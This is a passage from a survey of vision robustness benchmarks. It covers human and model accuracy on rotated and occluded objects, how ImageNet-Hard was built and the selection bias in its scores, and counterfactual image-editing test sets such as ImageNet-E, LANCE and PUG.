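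Each question offered two labels, one correct and one wrong that EfficientNet had scored as plausible, so guessing scores 50%. The 24 participants were students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed immediately, to interrupt further processing of the image. Participants then saw the same images again without a time limit and took two seconds per image on average.

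| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG (best of the five) | 100% | 70.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people were just as accurate when the object was rotated. The five networks' accuracy fell by 32 points on average, although all had done well in Abbas and Deny's larger comparison. One of them, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, so web-scale pretraining did not by itself solve the problem. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, did better, but its accuracy still fell by 14 points. The five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees,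 so the plain, synthetic look of the images does not explain the drop.

Half of the rotated images were ones that EfficientNet had misclassified, and this selection puts other networks at a disadvantage. The five networks averaged 54.2% on those images, barely better than guessing, and 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly. People with unlimited time were still close to 100% on the images EfficientNet had classified correctly, so the gap between people and networks is large even without the selection, though the selection exaggerates it.

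At 40 milliseconds, people made about as many errors as the networks, but on different images. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two observers who are each right on 70% of the images will agree, both right or both wrong, on 58% of them by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agree on 79%, which is halfway from 58% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other's than with people's. For example, all five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people saw from its overall shape that it could not be one.

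The multimodal language models varied more than the networks. By 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash was about one image short of human accuracy. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, scored 45.8%, below chance, possibly because any answer outside the two options counted as wrong. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell why Gemini did so well. Multimodal language models, like people, can use both labels while examining the picture, but this was as true of GPT-4o and Claude as of Gemini. Gemini may also have been trained on different data.

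### Whether the object can still be recognised

Critics can object that viewpoints found by search are unnatural, or that they hide the features that identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* distinguishes the two cases. An uncommon view shows the object's structure from an angle rare in photographs, such as a cushion from an odd side. An accidental view hides the structure, such as a painting seen exactly from its edge, where the picture isn't visible. The study examined how unstable the internal features of nine foundation models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, become as the viewpoint changes. Instability is a weakness at uncommon views but may be unavoidable at accidental ones.

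Dong and colleagues' results included many objects flipped over or viewed from above. They argued that such views occur in the real world and that people recognise them easily. The claim that they occur is reasonable, since street signs fall over and some cameras are mounted overhead. That people recognise them easily was the researchers' own judgement, which they did not test on participants. Limiting the camera's position does not ensure that people can recognise the objects either, because a search for high loss will favour any allowed view that hides the object's identity.

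The experiment with Finnish students, the nearest check, shows that rotation leaves plenty of information in the image, even in poses that a strong network misclassifies. But those poses came from 180 random rotations per object, not from an optimiser. The task was also easier because the students had only two labels to choose from, whereas a classifier on ImageNet-V has to choose among 1,000 classes. A person who cannot name a strange metal frame may still see that it is a stretcher and not a matchstick.

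Some angles also seem to be hard for everyone. People with little time often failed on objects whose long axis pointed towards them, such as a violin or a corkscrew, or whose telltale part was hidden, such as the face of a watch. The label ceiling of ImageNet-V is therefore unknown. It is unlikely to be near 50%, given how well people did on random rotations, but it could be well below 100%. The same applies to ImageNet-V+, where the search was more thorough.

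### Pasted masks and real occluders

The loss of information is easier to measure when an object is partly hidden. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a test for robot-control models, calculates the severity of occlusion by dividing an object's hidden area by its full area. If a mug would fill 10,000 pixels when fully visible and only 3,000 are visible, the severity is 0.7.

Researchers can create occlusion by pasting a box or a cut-out object over a picture, as in OOD-CV-v2, or they can collect pictures in which something really stands in front of the object. The two methods can give different results. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that TDAPNet, a network designed to ignore occluded features, worked reliably with artificial occluders but not with real ones.

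In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds. Their dataset, IRUO, has about 88,000 images of 23 classes, mostly animals, cropped from videos in which objects actually hide one another. Each object is labeled as unobstructed, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned only on unobstructed images.

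For the human baseline, 20 people each classified 200 images from a subset of 552, which had equal numbers of images for each class and level. The researchers excluded blurred and very small images from this subset and dropped the two least accurate participants.

| Top-1 accuracy | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
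| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Swin-B, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, stayed within three points of people at every occlusion level, a gap of about five of the 184 images per level. People lost nearly 15 points when more than half of the object was hidden, so most of Swin-B's 17-point loss is probably due to missing information. CompositionalNet, which was designed for occlusion, came last. The models that did best on unobstructed images generally also did best on occluded ones, and Kassaw and colleagues found no model with a special advantage under occlusion.

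To compare the two kinds of occluder, they also pasted boxes, patterns and cut-out objects over the unobstructed images. The next table uses the full test set, including blurred and small images.

| Top-1 accuracy | Nothing hidden | Up to half, real | Up to half, pasted objects | Over half, real | Over half, pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 86.3% | 59.7% | 73.1% |
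| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 37.6% | 47.7% | 35.4% |

Swin lost 30 points under heavy real occlusion and 16 to pasted objects, but much of this difference may come from image quality. The two tests use different pictures, and those with real occluders often show crowded scenes. In the subset without blurred and small images, the loss from heavy real occlusion was only 17 points.

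Kassaw and colleagues concluded that pasted occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones for ranking models. They supported this with a statistical test showing that the six types of occluder do not rank the 14 model versions at random. That test is easy to pass, because a few models that are clearly best or worst are enough. ViT ranked eighth under light real occlusion but last under every kind of light pasted occlusion. Pasted occluders seem adequate for telling a very good model from a poor one, but a developer choosing between two similar models should test them on real occluders.

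The shape of the occluder also matters. Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with solid grey boxes, with grids and lines, or with small scattered squares, and asked new groups of five people to classify the images. Swin nearly matched people when solid boxes hid the object but fell well behind when grids or lines hid the same area, with a difference of about nine points at the heaviest level. It also had more trouble with squares of four pixels or less than with squares of eight or more. The researchers suspect this is because Swin divides the image into patches of four by four pixels. A large box covers some patches completely and leaves others untouched, whereas a fine pattern covers part of nearly every patch. People can still recognise objects behind grids and lines, so this part of the error is a real weakness of the model.

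All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so IRUO's results do not show how foundation vision models handle occlusion. In *Beyond the Visible* (August 2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues still described occlusion as under-explored for multimodal language models. Their benchmark, O-Bench, contains questions about 1,365 images, which they composed in layers to make the occluding object plausible in the scene. The occlusion is still synthetic, so scores would need the same comparison with real occluders that Kassaw and colleagues made.

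## ImageNet-Hard: merging the images that older sets left unsolved, 2023

A model can also miss an object because of framing. ImageNet classifiers usually shrink a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keep only the central 224 by 224 pixels. A bird in the corner of a large photograph may then be only a few pixels wide or cropped out. Taesiri and colleagues measured how many errors better framing would fix, and built ImageNet-Hard from images that CLIP still got wrong with every framing they tried.

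### 324 crops of each picture

They resized each picture so that its shorter side had a chosen length, divided it into a three-by-three grid, and cut out a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell. Where the square extended beyond the picture, they filled the rest with black. They used 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and nine positions, which gave 324 crops per picture. When a square photograph is resized to 448 pixels wide, each crop is half as wide as the photograph. At 96 pixels, the whole photograph fits inside each crop, surrounded by black.

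An image counts as solved if the model classifies at least one of the 324 crops correctly. The researchers call the share of solved images the upper-bound accuracy, because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 and five ImageNet-trained networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32.

ViT-B/32 had the best result of the ImageNet-trained networks, 98.91%, compared with 82.59% from a single crop. Both figures accept either ImageNet's original label or any label from ReaL, a later relabelling that often allows several answers per image. With the original labels alone, AlexNet rose from 56% to 90%. Only 0.39% of the images, about 200, were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network. Some were too dark or blurred, and others showed an object in a rare form, several objects without a label for each, or an illusion such as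 a shadow that looks like a staircase.

With 324 tries, some successes will be luck. A guesser who names a different class each time would find the right one for 32.4% of images with 1,000 classes, and for all of them with 200. Taesiri and colleagues use this as their baseline, which is demanding because guesses that can repeat would succeed on about 28% and 80% of images, respectively. To reduce the role of luck, they also looked for the 36 most useful crops by repeatedly adding the crop that solved the most remaining images. The table uses the original labels.

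| Test set | Guessing, 36 tries | ResNet-50, 36 crops | CLIP, 36 crops | Guessing, 324 tries | ResNet-50, 324 crops | CLIP, 324 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.6% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 32.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.6% | 41.7% | 83.8% | 32.4% | 47.6% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 18.0% | 55.7% | 97.2% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 18.0% | 61.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 68.8% | 99.2% |
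| ObjectNet | 31.9% | 69.6% | 89.6% | 100% | 76.8% | 93.1% |

Luck explains little of ResNet-50's result on ImageNet, where it solved 94.5% of the images with 36 crops, while guessing would solve 3.6%. On ImageNet-A, it solved fewer images with 324 crops than guessing would, because a network often repeats the same wrong answer from crop to crop. CLIP solved 98.5% of ImageNet-A with 324 crops, which is weak evidence of ability because guessing would solve 100%, but with 36 crops it solved 97.2%, far above the 18% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that, given good framing, the older sets no longer challenge models like CLIP. The sketches support this conclusion least, since CLIP failed on 11% of them in every crop.

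Taesiri and colleagues also suggest that newer classifiers may owe much of their progress to finding the right part of a picture instead of describing it better. They point out that AlexNet's 90% is slightly above the 87.8% that ConvNeXt, a leading network of 2022, scores with one crop. The comparison is uneven because AlexNet's score uses the best crop for each image, chosen with knowledge of the answer. When they averaged ViT-B/32's predictions over all the zoomed-in crops, which doesn't require knowing the answer, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 3.6 points, compared with 21 points when they picked the best crop in hindsight. On sketches, averaging lowered accuracy by 6 points.

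Under the 324-crop rule, a model can succeed when the object is not visible. In another experiment, the researchers masked the main objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving only the background. Using the ReaL labels, ViT-B/32 classified 13% of these images correctly from one crop and 45% from the best crop of each image. Photographs of a class often share a setting, so a crop of the background may be enough to suggest the class.

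### Centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

The researchers calculated ResNet-50's upper-bound accuracy separately for each of the nine crop positions to see which were most useful. The centre was best on every set. It beat the worst position by only about one to five points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and the sketches, but by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and about 23 on ObjectNet.

They attribute ObjectNet's bias to its tall phone photographs, which have proportions of 2:3 or 9:16. Crops near the top or bottom of such a photograph are more likely to miss the object. In ImageNet-A, enlarging the photographs and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.58%. The filter Hendrycks and colleagues used may have contributed, because photographs of small objects that needed a closer crop were more likely to pass it.

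A model can therefore score higher on either set by focusing on the centre of each image, without getting better at recognising unusual objects or poses. An object detector also found more objects per image in both sets than in ImageNet photographs of the same classes, though the difference was much clearer for ImageNet-A. So clutter probably causes some of the errors that people had attributed to strange poses.

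But better focus explains only part of CLIP's lead. Even with the best of 324 crops, ResNet-50 solved 66.7% of ImageNet-A, less than the 71.3% that CLIP scored with one ordinary crop. Zooming in on the centre also made CLIP worse on both sets but helped all the ImageNet-trained networks. Taesiri and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP already finds the relevant region by itself. They also mention a simpler possibility, that CLIP needs some background and struggles with tightly cropped objects.

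### From 13,925 images to 10,980

The team wanted a set of images that better framing would not make easier to classify. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, the strongest of their six models, as a surrogate and kept an image only if CLIP misclassified all 324 crops of it. The images came from ImageNet (with the ReaL labels added), ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C.

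The photographs in ImageNet-C were cropped before they were corrupted, which sometimes cut out the object. Taesiri and colleagues therefore reapplied the corruptions to the full photographs and chose six corruptions on which CLIP did badly: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, changed brightness and zoom blur.

The first collection had 13,925 images. The researchers then cleaned it in three steps:

- They looked at every image and removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as a completely black picture labelled "great white shark". This left 13,630.
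- The first author flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of them, and another 38 students judged 50 each. An image stayed if all three students in the first group accepted its label, or if two did and everyone in the second group who had seen the image agreed. At least one person in the second group had to have seen it. This removed 2,280 images and left 11,350.
- They removed 370 images from eight classes that are hard to tell apart: sunglass and sunglasses, tub and bathtub, cradle and bassinet, and projectile and missile. The final set has 10,980 images.

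The students rejected almost three quarters of the images they reviewed, but they saw only images that one person had flagged. More than 90% of the 11,350 remaining images had no student review. The students' answers also do not provide a human score for the set, because judging whether a given label is acceptable is easier than naming the object from 1,000 classes.

The set's composition also affects its scores. CLIP failed on every crop of 11% of the roughly 50,000 sketches, so sketches should have supplied about 5,500 images, or two fifths of the first collection. By the same calculation, ImageNet-A supplied only a little over 100. A model that handles drawings badly will do badly on ImageNet-Hard even if it is good with photographs. The images are also not all independent. The selection rule allows the same photograph to enter several times, once clean and again with fog or snow, and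 ImageNet-Sketch already contained flipped and rotated copies.

The crops also don't completely rule out framing as the reason an image went unsolved. At the highest zoom, the nine crops of a square picture cover only about 43% of it, leaving wide strips between them. A small object in one of those strips never fills a crop. The researchers also applied the rule only to CLIP, so other models, which got just one crop per image for the launch scores, might solve many of the images with a different crop.

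### Launch scores

The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Hard and on ImageNet-Hard-4K, which contains the same images enlarged with GigaGAN, a generative model that fills in plausible detail. The enlarged images were shrunk to each classifier's input size before classification.

| Model | Trained on | Input size | ImageNet-Hard | ImageNet-Hard-4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (surrogate) | Image-text pairs | 224 | 1.86% | 1.81% |
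| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | Image-text pairs | 336 | 2.02% | 1.88% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text pairs | 224 | 15.60% | 13.04% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Image-text pairs | 224 | 15.93% | 14.33% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 224 | 7.34% | 7.08% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 224 | 14.74% | 13.93% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 224 | 18.52% | 18.12% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet labels | 224 | 16.57% | 12.94% |
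| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet labels | 600 | 23.20% | 18.67% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels and unlabelled images | 800 | 39.00% | 28.42% |

OpenCLIP is a family of openly released models trained the same way as CLIP. EfficientNet-L2, the Noisy Student model that beat CLIP on ImageNet-A, also has the highest score on ImageNet-Hard, 49 points below its 88.40% on ordinary ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from bad labels, which Taesiri and colleagues estimate at 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard.

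The 49-point gap is large, but it was measured on a small and unusual selection of images. The seven sources contain more than 450,000 images, counting each of the six corrupted versions separately, and only about 3% met the selection rule. The score measures how well a model does on images that CLIP failed to classify correctly, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail on new photographs.

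CLIP's own score of 1.86% results from how the images were selected, as does ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A. It is not zero, presumably because of small differences in how the researchers prepared the images or class descriptions. The 336-pixel version is closely related to the surrogate and makes many of the same mistakes. The dataset card and project page nevertheless present the 336-pixel version's score as evidence that even the most advanced models struggle.

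An OpenCLIP model with the same architecture as the surrogate, but trained on a different collection of 400 million image-text pairs, scored 8.8%, more than four times CLIP's score. The gap indicates how large the selection effect is. Even 8.8% may be too low for a fair comparison with other kinds of model, because the two models learned in the same way and probably share some failures.

Small changes to the set also affect scores, so anyone comparing them needs to know which version was used. Taesiri and colleagues reported 2.30% for the 336-pixel CLIP on an earlier version with 11,350 images. Its score fell to 2.02% after 370 images were removed, which means it had correctly classified about 39 of those images, more than one in ten.

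The set is more convincing for comparing models within the OpenCLIP family. Taesiri and colleagues tested 68 of them, all of which scored below 16%. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, accuracy rose steadily with size:

| OpenCLIP model, trained on LAION-2B | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 6.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 10.1% |
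| ViT-H/14 | 13.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 15.9% |

Training data mattered about as much as model size. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection, scored 15.6%, nearly the same as the much larger bigG. None of these models was used to select the images, and all were trained by the same method, so the differences in their scores probably reflect real differences in ability.

### Why EfficientNet-L2 came first

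EfficientNet-L2's lead is harder to interpret. It takes higher-resolution input than the other models in the table, it was trained on ImageNet's labels, and the researchers did not use it or a closely related model to select the images. Any of these could have raised its score.

Taesiri and colleagues noticed that models with larger inputs tended to do better. The three EfficientNets fit this pattern, scoring 16.57% at 224 pixels, 23.20% at 600 and 39.00% at 800. But they also differ in size, and the 800-pixel network, L2, had more training data. Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_l2.ns_jft_in1k* lists 480 million parameters and two training collections, ImageNet and the unlabelled images of JFT-300M. L2 was trained with the Noisy Student method, in which a network trained on ImageNet labels the extra images and a new network then learns from both collections. L2's resolution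 is also uncertain, because the ImageNet-Hard paper gives it as 800 pixels but cites a version of the model with 475 in its name.

Comparing otherwise similar models suggests a smaller effect of resolution. Two OpenCLIP versions of ConvNeXt-Base, trained on the same data, scored 5.57% at the standard input size and 5.50% at 320 pixels. A larger ConvNeXt scored 10.39% at the standard size and 11.20% in its best 320-pixel version, which had also been trained further. These increases in resolution are small, so they do not show the effect of using 800 pixels. Testing versions of EfficientNet-L2 trained on the same data at different input sizes would measure that effect more directly.

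ImageNet-Hard-4K does not settle the question either. Enlarging an image with GigaGAN adds invented detail rather than information from the original scene, and every model in the table did worse. EfficientNet-L2 had the largest drop, losing 10.6 points, or 27% of its original score. It may rely on fine detail that GigaGAN altered, but EfficientNet-B0, with an input of only 224 pixels, lost a similar 22%, so the sensitivity may have more to do with EfficientNets than with high resolution. Taesiri and colleagues concluded more narrowly that sharper texture is not what these images lack, and the results support this for the kind of texture GigaGAN produces.

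There is better evidence that ImageNet's labels help. ViT-B/32 trained on them scored 18.52%, while the best OpenCLIP model with the same architecture scored 6.13%, and neither model was used to select the images. A network trained on ImageNet can learn how its annotators distinguished buckets from barrels, for example, but a zero-shot model has to infer this from the class descriptions. ImageNet-Hard probably has many such borderline cases, because they are the ones a zero-shot model is most likely to get wrong.

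However, the OpenCLIP model's training also resembles the surrogate's, which could lower its score for the reason already given. Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would test one OpenCLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, keeping its architecture and resolution the same. A large gain would show that the labels matter. The second would build a matching set from images that EfficientNet-L2 misclassifies in all 324 crops and test the other models on it. If ImageNet-trained networks still beat OpenCLIP models of similar strength, the choice of surrogate would not explain their lead on ImageNet-Hard. If the order reversed, the choice of surrogate probably would explain it. Choosing images that several different models misclassify would make the result depend less on any one of them, and ImageNet-D was later built this way.

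### Related and distant mistakes

The researchers also gave the language model gpt-3.5-turbo each of EfficientNet-L2's wrong predictions with the correct label and asked whether the mistake was plausible. It judged 39.4% of the mistakes to be between related classes, such as bucket and barrel, and 60.6% between distant ones, such as cloak and jigsaw puzzle. EfficientNet-L2 was wrong on 61% of the set, so it confused distant classes on about 37% of all images and related ones on about 24%.

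This is a high share of distant mistakes for such an accurate model. Taesiri and colleagues say these mistakes often involve abstract pictures or objects in unusual poses or forms, such as a llama that EfficientNet-L2 labelled as a plectrum. For the related mistakes, they say the correct label may be debatable and an expert might have to decide, for instance between two species of fish.

But gpt-3.5-turbo received only the two class names, not the picture, so a mistake could count as distant even if the classifier had correctly named a second object, such as a jigsaw puzzle beside someone in a cloak. Crowded photographs are common in two of the source sets, so the 60.6% probably includes some such answers. Someone would have to check the pictures to find out how many.

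## Edited photographs and rendered scenes that change one attribute, 2023 to 2026

OOD-CV isolates one factor at a time, but uses photographs of different objects. A more direct test keeps the object the same. If a model recognises a llama in one picture but not in another that differs only in its background, the change in background caused the failure.

A picture is called a counterfactual when it shows how a scene would have looked with one thing changed. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), the change must be meaningful, the image must stay photorealistic, and comparing it with the original must provide information about causes.

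The reasoning fails if the edit changes anything else. A good experiment therefore includes a control image that goes through the same editing process but keeps the original attribute. If accuracy falls on the control too, the editing itself causes part of the drop.

### ImageNet-E: new backgrounds, sizes and positions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, edited 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, each with a mask marking the animal's pixels. They changed the background with a diffusion model, which adds noise to the photograph and then removes it over 50 steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture, measures its complexity and nudges it towards more or less complexity. It then puts the original animal, with matching noise, back in its place. This produces the same animal in a redrawn setting, without the hard edges of a pasted cut-out.

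Li and colleagues measure a background's complexity with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves. They add up the strengths of all the waves, so a background full of texture scores high and a plain one scores low.

To change the animal's size, position or direction, the program removes the animal, fills the hole, transforms the cut-out and blends it back in over 25 steps. Direction means rotation within the picture, so no version shows another side of the animal. Each photograph has 11 versions, for a total of 47,872 images in 373 classes. One version is the control, for which the program adds and removes noise without steering the background.

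| Points of top-1 accuracy lost | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 15.3 | 12.3 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.3 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 20.1 | 16.1 |
| Animal reduced to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 25.3 | 19.9 |
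| Reduced to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Rotated | 25.1 | 15.0 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 16.2 |
| *Accuracy on the originals* | *92.7%* | *95.4%* | *97.6%* | *80.0%* | *88.0%* |

Simplifying the background also lowered accuracy, although Li and colleagues expected it to make animals easier to see. Models may have lost helpful context, such as the water around a fish. Moving the animal lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points. It seems to do more damage than any other edit because the researchers moved only animals that they had already shrunk.

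Shrinking causes a large loss even without the move. In a standard 224-pixel input, 5% of the picture is about 50 by 50 pixels, so some detail disappears. Li and colleagues say that people can still recognise the animals, but did not test this with participants.

The results are also relevant to why EfficientNet-L2 did so well on ImageNet-Hard. Across the edits, its 800-pixel version lost 4.9 points on average and its 475-pixel version lost 5.3, so higher resolution made little difference to these losses, even for small animals.

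CLIP did worse than ViT-B/16, an ImageNet-trained network with the same architecture. With more complex backgrounds, its accuracy fell 6.9 points more, but much of the gap seems to come from the editing process, which also hurt CLIP more in the control. Subtracting each model's control loss reduces the gap to 2.8 points. Fine-tuning the larger CLIP on ImageNet halved its loss from complex backgrounds, to 6.2 points. But fine-tuning a smaller CLIP lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 35.3%.

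Li and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which CLIP gained robustness to unfamiliar kinds of image but lost some robustness to attribute changes, though they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that zero-shot CLIP often gives similar animals nearly equal scores, so a small change is enough to make the wrong one score highest.

The ImageNet-E team also checked whether the edited images still resembled ImageNet, using the Fréchet inception distance. This measure compares the statistics of a neural network's representations of two image collections, and a lower score means the collections are more alike. With random backgrounds, ImageNet-E scored 15.6, compared with 35.0 for ImageNet-9, an older set with pasted backgrounds. Two programs for detecting out-of-distribution images also showed little difference from ImageNet. These checks support the claim that the images are close to ImageNet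 overall, but they cannot show that each edit changed only one attribute.

The main set contains only animals because diffusion models of the time produced poor images of people. A larger version covers 919 classes, and average accuracy losses on it were bigger, at 12.2 points for background changes and 22.2 for size changes.

Li and colleagues then used the results to improve a ResNet-50, training it on images with randomly replaced backgrounds. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, from 77.5% to 79.0%, and by 1.3 points on ImageNet-E. These gains do not show that the training fixed a weakness with backgrounds in particular.

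### LANCE: a language model proposes the edit

ImageNet-E covers only the changes that its makers programmed. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, let a language model suggest them. Suppose a photograph labelled "dog sled" shows huskies in the snow. The method works as follows:

- A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph.
- A language model changes one part of the caption, for example "husky" to "schnauzer". It can change the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture, such as photograph to sculpture. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5 turbo.
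- A filter rejects the edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the correct label or to the words they replace.
- A technique called null-text inversion finds noise and settings from which Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, can reproduce the photograph. Stable Diffusion then runs again with the new caption, reusing part of its record of which image regions relate to one another, so that the rest of the scene stays in place.
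- CLIP checks that the picture has changed in the same way as the caption.

Prabhu and colleagues used photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context, so the drops may be larger than for typical classes. For comparison, they used a reconstruction with the caption unchanged and a version with a random word in the caption replaced.

| Top-1 accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
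|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructions | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The LANCE edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. The reconstructions barely lowered it, so inversion alone is not the cause. But the reconstructions don't test for flaws that appear only when Stable Diffusion generates something new. The random-word edits are a better test, because their Fréchet distance from the originals was 51.6, close to LANCE's 55.4 and far above the reconstructions' 13.6. ResNet-50 lost only one point on the random-word edits, which suggests that visual flaws explain little of its drop on the LANCE edits. CLIP lost 6.1 points, most of its LANCE drop, so its result is weaker evidence about the effect of the particular changes that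 the language model chose.

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images. They gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what was necessary and 3.7 for making the requested change. They judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. If 5% of the images no longer show the labelled object, a model with 80% accuracy could lose about four points for that reason alone. With so few images rated, the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

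Some edits changed too much. Turning a typewriter into a stapler removed the space bar, which was the labelled object. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and build. Background edits affected the models' confidence most but had the lowest success rating, 3.3, because the program sometimes altered the wrong region. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds to these doubts by reporting that null-text inversion gives different results when synonyms replace the words in a prompt, although the paper promotes a rival method.

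### Learned class tokens and the plate in the grass

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, generated new images instead of editing existing ones, to test, for example, whether a classifier that recognises plates would still recognise them in the grass. A ResNet-50 correctly classified only 2% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass".

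The grass caused little of the drop in accuracy on plates. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were nearly always empty. The researchers therefore created a new "word" for each class, a list of numbers that Stable Diffusion processes like any other word. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only these numbers until prompts containing the word reproduced ImageNet's training photographs of that class. With the learned word for plate, moving from ordinary images to grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. Accuracy on empty plates was 6%. Real photographs of a plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that the lack of food was the problem.

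The team learned such words for all 1,000 classes and used them to generate ImageNet*, a set of images in 23 settings, including weather, lighting, colours and art styles. Each image shows a different object, so the set can measure the effect of a change only on average. A model's drop in accuracy is its accuracy on plain generated images minus its accuracy on generated images with the change. Because both groups of images are generated, the effect of their synthetic look largely cancels out.

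CLIP was used to remove images that did not seem to show both the object and the setting. This kept 80% of the images for grass, 48% for rain and 30% for "a person and a [class name]". Crowd workers found the object and the setting more often in these images than in Bing search results, and filtering improved the images further. But the filter also removes images of objects that CLIP has trouble recognising, which could make the set too easy for CLIP and similar models.

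Vendrow and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images predicts some kinds of robustness better than others. More accurate classifiers tended to improve more on new backgrounds than under new lighting. For example, "in the water" and "studio lighting" lowered accuracy by similar amounts on average, but better classifiers gained more on "in the water" images.

### PUG: scenes from a game engine

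A 3D engine avoids unintended edits because the researcher sets every property of the scene. *PUG* (2023), from a team at Meta, used Unreal Engine, software for video games and film effects. PUG: ImageNet has 88,328 images of 724 3D objects from 151 ImageNet classes. The team varied the background, size, texture, lighting, camera angle and pose one at a time.

| Top-1 accuracy | ImageNet photographs | Camera turned left or right | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
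|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 52.2% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.0% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 45.6% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

The gaps in this table range from 20.5 to 78.4 points, and most are much larger than those from edited photographs. They do not measure the effect of one attribute, because the table compares rendered scenes with ImageNet photographs, and each gap therefore also includes the effects of rendering and of the particular 3D objects. Accuracy on the same objects in a default scene would separate these effects, but the table does not include it. The team also did not test people, so it is unclear how many of the images with altered lighting anyone could recognise.

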